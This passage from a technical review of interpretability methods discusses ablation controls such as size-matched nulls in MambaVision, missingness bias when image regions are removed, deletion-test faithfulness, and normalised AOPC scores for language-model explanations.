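The paper's solution is to measure each candidate twice:

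score = (effect of ablating it after removing the primary heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

The test measures the chance that a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5. The new score reached 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation and 0.67 for the best other score computed on the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40. Finding the backups therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does. The main drawback is that someone has to identify the primary heads first.

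*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching has a related problem. The effect it assigns to one component also includes interactions with others, so in the same GPT-2 task it misses some components and overstates the importance of others.

Small ablation effects can also be misleading when components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which the components add up. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum −0.5 + c₁ + c₂ is positive. On input A both components equal 1, so the sum is 1.5. On input B both equal −0.25, so the sum is −1. Zeroing either component gives 0.5 on A and −0.75 on B, and neither answer changes. But patching, which here means copying either component's value from A into the run on B, raises the sum to 0.25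 and flips the answer. Patching measures how much a component differs between two inputs, while zeroing measures its level on one input, so a component can score high on patching and low on zeroing even if no other component compensates for its removal.

### Matching the number of layers

Another problem with comparing kinds of block is that a network may contain more of one kind than another. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all the layers of one type from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 18 layers of linear attention (a recurrent variant that needs less compute) and 6 of ordinary attention.

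Removing either the linear layers or the attention layers brought accuracy on a four-option knowledge test close to guessing, so accuracy couldn't show which removal did more damage. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the linear layers but only to 625 without the attention layers.

To allow for the unequal numbers, Borobia and colleagues also removed six layers at random, in five separate draws. The average perplexity was 41,154, which is 66 times as high as when they removed the six attention layers. The attention layers look relatively dispensable only if this average includes the one draw that removed the network's first layer, which reached 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, and compared with those, the attention layers look more important than average. Borobia and colleagues urge caution about this control because its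 variance is so high.

They also warn against comparing effect sizes between their two hybrid models. Removing a layer from Qwen3.5 also removes its feed-forward part. In Falcon-H1, attention and a Mamba-2 mixer run side by side in every block, and the ablation removes one of the two but leaves the feed-forward part in place.

### A control of the same size

A stricter control matches the size and position of the change that an ablation makes. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) developed one for MambaVision, an image classifier with two convolutional stages followed by two stages that combine Mamba mixers and attention. They tested three sizes, T, S and B. The smallest, T, has six Mamba mixers and six attention mixers. For comparison, they also tested two transformers without Mamba mixers. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution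 throughout, while Swin-T lowers it in stages, as MambaVision does. They evaluated every ablation on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

The unit is the output of one Mamba or attention mixer, before the network adds it to the residual path. Let x be this output for one token, and let x̄ be its average over 256 reference images and all their tokens. Replacing x with x̄ is the same as adding the difference

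Δ = x̄ − x

to the residual path. The damage could come from losing what the block computed. It could also arise because the network is sensitive to any change of that size at that point.

Kousar and Zia test this by adding an equally large change that has little to do with the block's computation. The *shuffled null* moves the values of Δ to different channels, in the same order for every image. The *sign-flip null* leaves each value in its channel but reverses the sign of about half. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), the shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1) and the sign-flipped version (3, 1, 0, −2). All three have a length of √14. The sign-flip null is the weaker control because about half the channels still receive the real change.

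For each block b, the *content effect* is

C_b = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

in percentage points. If C is positive, the real ablation does more harm than an unrelated change of the same size. Kousar and Zia average the shuffled null over ten orders because a single one can mislead. In the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

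A block can have a content effect of zero even when the network depends on its content. Suppose a block is the only source of two numbers, a and b, both with a mean of zero, and the network outputs them unchanged. Mean ablation replaces them with zeros, for a squared error of a² + b². The shuffled null adds −b to the first number and −a to the second, which gives the same error, so the content effect is zero even though the block supplies the whole output. C measures whether the rest of the network is more sensitive to the direction of the real change than to other directions, and Kousar and Zia describe it in similar terms.

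Blocks that do little damage can't have large positive content effects, so comparing C between models favours robust ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculate a *content share*:

R = √( Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² )

where d_b is the damage from ablating block b and v_b is the sampling variance of C_b, which they subtract because noise inflates the square. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

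### Damage and content in five models

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, ignoring sign (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 (0.06–0.31) |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 (0.25–0.61) |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 (0.00–0.46) |
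| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 (0.22–0.26) |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) |

In MambaVision-T, the nulls did nearly the same damage as the real ablations. Across its blocks, real and null damage had a rank correlation of 0.83, and the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The significant effects in the two transformers show that the method can detect content effects.

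The content shares tell a different story. Relative to the damage, content matters about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. The clearest difference between these two models is that removing a block from MambaVision-T does much less harm. (The share for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero.)

DeiT-Small's unusually high share of 0.91 depends heavily on its first layer. R squares the content effects, so a block counts as content-specific even when the null does more harm than the real ablation. In the first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null a drop of 10.1. Leaving this layer out of the calculation lowers R to about 0.46.

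The first block of Swin-T has the opposite effect on R, which rises from 0.24 to about 0.43 when the block is excluded. Ablating it causes a 6.7-point drop, which makes up 70% of the sum in the denominator, but its content effect is small. With their first blocks excluded, the two transformers have similar content shares. This is probably the fairer comparison with MambaVision, whose early stages are convolutional and contain none of the ablated mixers. On this comparison, MambaVision-S has about the same content share as the transformers, and MambaVision-T has a lower one.

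### The block that looked most important

Kousar and Zia follow one block of MambaVision-T, L2B4, through all their controls. It is the first attention mixer in the third of the network's four stages. Ablating it lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, so it would rank first in an ordinary ablation study.

At L2B4, the shuffled null causes a drop of 1.29 points and the sign-flip null causes a drop of 1.35. The content effect is therefore slightly negative (−0.16 and −0.21), and neither value is significant after correcting for testing twelve blocks. Changes that don't remove what L2B4 computed do at least as much harm as ablating it.

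The size of the change largely explains the ranking. Ablating L2B4 alters the residual path by 30% of its length, the largest change for any block. Across the six attention mixers, null damage rises almost exactly in proportion to the size of the change, at 5.4 points per unit. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between block types. Changes of about 19% cause 0.58 points of damage at one attention mixer but only 0.08 at one Mamba mixer.

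This removes the usual reason for calling L2B4 the most important block, but it doesn't show that the block is unimportant. Its role is clearer when other blocks are missing too. Kousar and Zia ablated four pairs of blocks and measured how much the harm from removing both exceeded the sum of their separate effects. For L2B4 and the next attention mixer, L2B5, this excess was 0.84 points larger than in the matching null. None of the other three pairs differed significantly from its null.

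### When accuracy, rank and log-probability disagree

Kousar and Zia also recorded the log-probability of the correct class and its rank among the thousand classes. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the log-probability but not the rank, so comparing the two helps separate a change in confidence from a change in the order of the classes.

In L3B3, the last attention mixer of MambaVision-T, the real ablation lowers accuracy by 0.19 points more than the null, but the null lowers log-probability by 0.066 more than the real ablation. Across the twelve blocks, the content effects in accuracy and in log-probability have a correlation of only 0.06. The effects on log-probability are significant in almost every block, while the effects on accuracy are significant in one.

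The rank results mostly agree with the accuracy results. For L2B4, the average of log(1 + rank), where a correct prediction has rank 0, rises by 0.0238 under the real ablation and by 0.0235 and 0.0229 under the two nulls. The differences in log-probability therefore seem to be mainly changes in confidence.

MambaVision is especially prone to such changes. Its training used softened labels and blended images, and MambaVision-T is right 82% of the time but has an average confidence of only 61%. An ablation that makes the model more confident can raise the average log-probability of the correct class even as accuracy falls.

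The choice of measure also affects the comparison between models. MambaVision-T and Swin-T have content shares of 0.20 and 0.24 when measured by accuracy, but 0.06 and 0.37 when measured by rank.

### Removing all blocks of one type

Ablating MambaVision's blocks one at a time greatly understates their combined effect. Kousar and Zia ablated all the Mamba mixers or all the attention mixers at once and compared the damage with the sum of the single-block effects.

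A group of blocks needs a more careful null because the blocks' changes may point in similar directions and add up on the residual path. Shuffling each block differently would destroy this alignment, so Kousar and Zia also ran an aligned null, which uses the same shuffle for every block in a stage and preserves the angles between the blocks' changes.

| Blocks removed | Damage (points) | Damage ÷ sum of single effects | Aligned null damage (points) | Null damage ÷ sum of single null effects |
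|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, all Mamba | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| T, all attention | 20.58 | 6.96 | 7.81 | 2.52 |
| S, all Mamba | 3.14 | 4.04 | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| S, all attention | 9.32 | 5.20 | 3.82 | 2.05 |
| B, all Mamba | 2.42 | 4.76 | 0.40 | 1.59 |
| B, all attention | 9.10 | 8.44 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

Some excess over the sum is expected even without backups, because an image stays correctly classified until its margin is used up. The nulls show this effect, reaching 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum. The real ablations reach 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum, so neither the size of the changes nor their alignment explains most of the damage. This is the study's strongest evidence that the content of MambaVision's blocks matters.

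Kousar and Zia call the excess "compensation", by analogy with self-repair. But the damage from removing a group isn't enough to tell whether the remaining blocks respond to the loss, as McGrath and colleagues observed, or already carried the same information. Kousar and Zia also show that testing pairs is a poor substitute for testing groups. For nine of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, removing both blocks did significantly more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Both blocks were of the same type in all nine pairs. For three of the four strongest pairs, however, the aligned null reproduced nearly all of the excess.

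The same pattern appears inside the Mamba mixers. Kousar and Zia replaced the mixers' token-dependent coefficients with fixed averages. In MambaVision-T, performance fell by at most 0.23 points when they did this in one mixer and by 1.14 points when they did it in all six. When they removed only the dependence on the image and kept a fixed profile across positions, performance fell by 0.79 points, about 20% of the drop from ablating all six mixers themselves. That share was 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B.

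A test on a small Mamba language model checked whether this method could detect token-dependent coefficients when they matter. The model had to copy a random sequence, and its accuracy fell from 19% to zero when all the coefficients were held fixed.

### Limits of the MambaVision results

In MambaVision-T, removing all the attention mixers does more than five times as much damage as removing all the Mamba mixers. The difference could be due to position rather than mixer type, because the Mamba mixers always come first within a stage and the attention mixers last. Separating the effects of position and mixer type would require training hybrids with their blocks in different orders.

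Only one trained checkpoint is available for each size of MambaVision, so it is unknown how much these results would vary between training runs. The three models also differ in their mix of block types as well as in size, from 6 Mamba and 6 attention mixers in T to 7 Mamba and 5 attention mixers in S.

The nulls are also synthetic. Shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small, which may be why it did so much harm in DeiT-Small's first layer. The sign-flip null avoids this problem and gave similar results for MambaVision-T. As a further check, Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its output on another image. This ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96 and L2B4 still first. But this test can't be used to confirm that the content effect is close to zero, because it changes the output by about √2 times as much as mean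 ablation does.

The results also depend on the images. On images with Gaussian noise, ablating the first Mamba mixer lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null did, while at L2B4 the null lowered it by 4.0 points more than the ablation did. On clean images, neither block had a significant content effect on accuracy.

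## Removing parts of the input

Experimenters can also leave a network intact and remove part of its input, such as a patch of a photograph. The change in the output shows how much it depends on that region. If two networks take the same images, experimenters can remove the same regions for both and compare the results without matching a filter in one network to an attention head in the other. But one network may be able to run on an image with a piece missing while the other can't.

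### Filling a hole or dropping a token

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, so every pixel needs a value. An experimenter who deletes a region must therefore fill it with something, such as black, the dataset's average colour, noise or a blurred copy. As with replacement values for internal units, no fill is neutral by default. A black square, for example, has sharp edges, which many filters respond to.

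In a vision transformer (ViT), each patch's token includes a code for its position, and the attention blocks can process any number of tokens. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use this to remove a region without filling it in. They delete the region's tokens before the first attention block and run the network on the rest, which keep their position codes. If a region doesn't line up with the patches, they drop the token for every patch it touches, so the transformer loses slightly more of the image than the region itself.

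Dropping a token increases the attention weight on the remaining tokens, because attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens present. Suppose one token attends equally to four patches with values 4, 0, 0 and 0, so it receives their average, 1. Dropping one of the patches with value 0 raises the average to 1.33. Painting that patch black instead gives (4 + b)/4, where b is the value the network computes for a black patch. The two methods agree only if b is 1.33.

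### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for the distortion a fill introduces. They compared a ResNet-50 (26 million weights) with a ViT-S (22 million) on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To remove a patch, they painted it black for the ResNet and dropped the matching token for the ViT. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, and used a ResNet-50's saliency map to rank the patches by salience for both networks.

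With half of each image blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which looks like a grid of black squares. The ViT's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused much of the change. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. When the ViT's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

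Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results for ResNet, and other convolutional networks showed the same bias. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but it leaves some information intact, since people can still roughly recognise a fully blurred image.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two effects by also painting patches black for the ViT. The ViT with black patches showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage comes from the ViT itself or from its training, which followed a different schedule from the ResNet's.

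### Effects on LIME explanations

LIME removes random sets of regions from an image and scores each region by fitting a linear regression to the effects. COAR scores units in the same way. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each image and measured the logit of the original class.

They repeated this for the ResNet with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. For all 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of highest-scoring patches using the overlap ratio that Bau and colleagues used for filters and trees (here, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one). Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two, which gives an overlap of about 0.05. The ResNet's lists overlapped only slightly more than random ones, so changing the fill colour changed most of the explanation. The ViT's explanations could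 not change, because a dropped token has no colour. This gives the experimenter one less choice to make, but doesn't show that the scores are right.

A better test removes the highest-scoring patches and counts how many predictions change. On the ResNet, removing LIME's top patches changed predictions no faster than removing random ones. On the ViT, it changed them much faster.

Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half the patches missing from every image. The ViT's results changed little, but LIME's top patches now clearly outperformed random ones on the ResNet. The black squares had therefore probably hidden the effect of the patches' content in the original ResNet. Retraining doesn't make the original network's explanations reliable, though, because the retrained network has different weights and may rely on different parts of the image.

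### Dropping one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, built on this work by computing a leave-one-out score for each of the 196 tokens in a ViT-B/16, using the probability of the correct class as the output measure. To find images on which a network relies on the background, they divided the highest score outside the object's bounding box by the highest score inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box, and in some of these images that token covered a watermark.

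Three ViTs with the same architecture but different training had different average ratios on 26,317 images that all three classified correctly. The ratio was 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.68 for the one pretrained to reconstruct missing parts of images, and 0.35 for the one pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. A change in training can therefore nearly halve the ratio even when the architecture and removal method stay the same. A similar gap between a ViT and a convolutional network wouldn't show that the architecture was responsible.

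Kang and colleagues argue that an image with a dropped token stays within the network's natural input space. This claim seems too strong for a ViT trained in the usual way, which receives all 196 tokens for every training image. Dropping one token is a small change, but dropping half of them could take the input as far from the training data as a black patch does.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

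Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by how far removal shifts the overall mix of predictions:

bias = KL(class frequencies on ablated inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs)

Suppose a network labels 50% of intact brain scans "healthy", but 90% of scans with missing patches. The bias is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

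The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If removal changed as many predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy", the bias would be zero. The bias can also be positive when the model is responding sensibly, because "healthy" is a reasonable prediction once the tumour is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by avoiding the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. When they filled other patches with zeros, the predictions of a ViT trained on brain scans still shifted towards "healthy".

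Their correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its logits z:

corrected logits = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on an ablated input matches the network's original prediction on the intact one. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias as much as retraining the network or masking attention to the missing patches, and sometimes more. They also found that built-in support for missing inputs can make the bias worse, as it did on two datasets with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly.

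The correction needs only a network's logits, so researchers could apply it to both convolutional networks and transformers, although Sridhar and colleagues tested only a ViT on images. Any explanation would then describe the corrected network rather than the original. The correction also can't recover evidence that the removal destroyed.

### The deletion test

Researchers use the same kind of removal to judge explanations. The deletion test measures whether the regions that an explanation ranks highest are the ones the network's output depends on. For one image, it works as follows:

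1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their attribution, highest first.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say the first 5%, with the fill value and record the probability of the same class again.
4. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

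A low area means that the probability fell early, so the explanation ranked influential pixels highest. Suppose someone removes an image in four equal steps and the probability goes from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is 0.31. If a different ranking gives 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.79, so the first explanation is more faithful by this test. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high area is better.

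The area also depends on how confident the network was at the start and how it responds to the fill, so comparing areas between networks requires some normalisation.

### How the fill reorders explanations

Even in a linear model, the best ranking of pixels depends on the value that replaces them. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight and xᵢ its original value.

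| Pixel | Weight | Value | Fall in output with black (r = 0) | Fall in output with grey (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A faithful explanation should rank A first if parts of the input are removed by turning them black, but B first if they are turned grey, because turning A grey makes it brighter and raises the output.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) works out which attribution methods do best in this linear setting. With zero fill, the best methods rank pixels by weight times value, as gradient times input and integrated gradients do. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the paper concludes that the best methods rank by weight alone. The sign in this second result should be reversed, because the noise only brightens pixels, so the output falls fastest if pixels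 with the most negative weights come first. With either sign, the best order under added noise doesn't depend on the pixels' values, whereas under zero fill it does.

They then ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried eleven fills, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and the rankings were just as unstable on a ViT. Someone who wanted to favour a particular method could probably find a fill that ranked it first.

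The insertion test gave more stable rankings on the ResNet, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The stability may therefore reflect how the network responds to unusual images more than the quality of the explanations.

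Ideally, a fill erases information without producing unusual images, but the common fills that erase more also produce stranger images. An image made entirely of fill should contain no evidence for any class, yet the ResNet assigned several such images to a class with high confidence.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model causes a different problem, because the model can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes some of the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings.

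Picard and colleagues propose a separate fill image for each network, optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero. This achieved a better balance than the common fills. But the images differed greatly across the nine networks they tried, so comparing two architectures this way would mean filling the removed parts with different pixels for each, even though the method is the same.

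### An audit on wafer maps

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used the deletion test to compare explanations across architectures. Their data are 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers that show which chips failed. They trained four networks to sort the maps into eight defect patterns and a class for no pattern. They trained each network three times, from different random seeds, and tested it on 198 maps per seed. They removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to zero, the value for background in these maps.

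They gave each network an explainer suited to its design:

- *Grad-CAM* takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part. It needs a layer whose output is laid out like an image. Jia and colleagues used it for ResNet18 (with an added attention module called CBAM), DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny.
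- *Attention Rollout* estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token, the extra token from which a ViT makes its prediction. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each block, mixes them equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across blocks. Jia and colleagues used it for ViT-Tiny.

As a control, they applied RISE to all four networks. RISE runs a network on 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to the class for that copy. It needs no access to the network's internals.

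| Network | Own explainer | Random pixel order | RISE | Own explainer, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. The first column averages results over three seeds, and the others use one. Every column except the last uses zero fill.

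ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout scored far better than the other three pairs, although it was the least accurate classifier. Its lead remained when Jia and colleagues kept only the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks and only slightly better on Swin-Tiny, so the large gap is between Attention Rollout, which works on these maps, and Grad-CAM, which mostly doesn't.

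### Why Swin-Tiny is in the comparison

Jia and colleagues suspected that an explainer is more faithful when it uses the same operations the network uses to reach its decision. Comparing ViT-Tiny with the convolutional networks can't test this because they differ in too many ways. ViT-Tiny is a transformer with a class token, while the convolutional networks end in a grid of features. Swin-Tiny combines the two designs, using attention only within small windows and lowering the resolution in stages to a small grid of features, which it averages to classify the image. It has no class token, so Attention Rollout doesn't apply, but Grad-CAM does.

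Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are both transformers, but Swin-Tiny's faithfulness score of 0.432 is much closer to the convolutional networks' scores than to ViT-Tiny's. Jia and colleagues conclude that the form of the final feature map matters more than the architecture family.

The result rules out the simplest account, that transformers are easier to explain than convolutional networks. It can't fully separate the effect of the feature map's form from that of the explainer, because every network that ended in a grid also used Grad-CAM. Resolution is another possible cause. Swin-Tiny's final grid is 2 by 2 on these maps, and the standard ResNet18 and DenseNet121 designs would give the same size. An explanation with four values can do little more than pick out a quarter of the wafer, while ViT-Tiny's explanation has 256 patches.

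Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny to separate the effect of the explainer from that of the network. It scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. This may not show that the explainer makes the difference, because an example in the paper shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network. A blank map doesn't rank the parts of the input, so it will score like a random order however well gradients work in general. One would expect a blank map if they took the gradients at the output of the last block, where only the class token affects the prediction.

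A more informative control used only the last block's attention from the class token to the patches. It scored 0.367, between full Rollout and a random order, so a large part of Rollout's success comes from tracing attention through all the blocks.

### Model, explainer and perturbation

With RISE, all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130, so the large differences in the first column don't mean that some of these networks are inherently harder to explain. RISE also has an advantage in this test, because it finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and the test removes those pixels the same way.

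With blur fill, ResNet18 moved from third place to first and DenseNet121 from last to second, while ViT-Tiny, which had been first, and Swin-Tiny fell to the bottom. The order was therefore reshuffled rather than reversed, as Jia and colleagues' summary describes it. The last three are within 0.02 of each other, and the blur results come from a single seed. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise. This would penalise an explanation like ViT-Tiny's, which concentrates on a few small spots.

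The ranking also changed on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects that the networks labeled good or defective. With zero fill, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 scored best at 0.413 and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny scored worst at 0.770. The networks' RISE scores were no longer close, ranging from 0.656 to 0.938. The images may not be the only reason for these changes, because these networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet and Jia and colleagues tested only one seed.

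Missingness bias could explain the high scores. All the test images showed defects, and an area of 0.938 means that DenseNet121's predicted probability of a defect stayed high through almost the whole deletion. The network may treat a blacked-out region as a defect. If so, no ranking of the pixels could produce a low score.

Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, explainer and perturbation, and isn't a fixed property of an explanation method. Their results support this well. Changing the explainer removed most of the differences between networks on the wafer maps, and changing only the fill altered the order of the networks.

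### Whether dropping and filling are the same procedure

Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels in the same way for all four networks, including the ViT. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the ResNet received black patches and the ViT received fewer tokens, so the two studies tested different things.

Filling pixels for both networks shows how each responds to the same kind of alteration, but the damage includes each network's missingness bias, which may be much larger in one than in the other. Dropping tokens where possible and filling pixels elsewhere comes closer to measuring what each network can do without the region. But the removal method then varies with the architecture, which breaks Mill's condition that only one thing should change, so a difference in damage could come from either the method or the architecture.

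Both methods reveal where the missing region was. Black patches show its outline, and the position codes of the remaining tokens show which positions are empty. If someone removes exactly the patches that contain a dog, both networks could still use the shape of the gap to recognize the dog.

There is little direct evidence on how often the two methods lead to different conclusions. In a related comparison on 4,375 images, Kang and colleagues checked whether dropping single tokens and adding noise to the pixels gave the same answer about whether a ViT relied more on the object or the background. The results matched for 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on how the ViT had been trained and how they summarised the token scores. The disagreement isn't all due to the removal method, because they added noise to the whole object or background at once, and the noise only partly hid it.

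The most useful design is in Jain and colleagues' appendix, which tests the ViT with both black patches and dropped tokens. This lets a researcher compare the ResNet and the ViT on the same altered images, and compare the two removal methods within the ViT. If both methods identify the same important regions in the ViT, those regions can be compared with the ResNet's without worrying much about how the patches were removed. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because black patches bias the ResNet's score, while dropping tokens largely avoids that bias in the ViT's.

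## Putting scores from different models on one scale

A deletion score depends on the network as well as on the explanation. When researchers delete the input, a confident network's confidence can drop further, and a network that relies on one word loses confidence sooner than one that relies on many. Researchers have to separate these effects from the quality of the explanation to tell whether explanations are more faithful for one architecture than for another.

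### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Research on language models mostly uses the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), which is the average fall in the output as features disappear one by one. For an input x with N features,

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

where f is the model's output and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. The order of removal gives two measures. *Comprehensiveness* removes the features with the highest attributions first, so a high value is better. *Sufficiency* removes those with the lowest attributions first, so a low value is better, because the features that remain should be enough to keep the output up.

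*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes sufficiency a little differently, as the drop when only the top features remain. The two descriptions are consistent, since removing features from the bottom of a ranking leaves the top ones.

Studies differ in how much of the input they remove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes one to five tokens from short texts but 1% to 5% of the tokens from long ones. Five tokens are half of a ten-token prompt, so the test can be much harsher for short texts. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, removes the same percentage of features at each step, so that every input goes through the same number of steps.

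### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use two linear models in *Normalized AOPC* to show that matching the steps isn't enough. Each model takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs their weighted sum. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1. Weight times value is the correct attribution for a linear model, so we know the correct feature ranking for each.

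| Features removed | First model, highest first | Second model, highest first | First model, lowest first | Second model, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both measures, although both explanations are perfect. It simply relies on fewer features.

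Some studies, such as *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), divide the drop by the model's original confidence. This corrects for differences in starting confidence, but it changes nothing here because both models start at 1.

Edin and colleagues instead use the range of scores that each model can reach. No order of removal gives the first model less than 0.50 or more than 0.75, and the second model's limits are 0.35 and 0.90. The normalised score is

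(AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The perfect explanations then score (0.75 − 0.50)/0.25 = 1 and (0.90 − 0.35)/0.55 = 1. (The formula printed in the paper, and again in the version that Edin and colleagues published in 2025, subtracts the upper limit in the numerator. That would give a perfect explanation 0 and the worst one −1. It is probably a slip, because the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower limit.)

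Interactions between features shift the limits even more. Edin and colleagues also consider a model that outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is present. Its comprehensiveness can range from 0.325 to 0.60. Replacing each "or" with "and" changes the range to 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst feature ranking in the "and" model scores higher than the best one in the "or" model.

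To find the limits for a text with 12 features, one would have to compare 479 million orders of removal. These orders pass through only 4,096 different sets of features, so a search that stored the output for each set would need at most 4,096 runs of the model. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one feature at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. With B = 5 and the language model BERT, the search took about a minute for a 100-feature text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on one graphics processor. Beam search can miss the true extremes, making the estimated range too narrow, and a very good explanation could then score above 1.

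### Twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models, each with one of four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2) and trained to classify texts from one of five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp and about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT.

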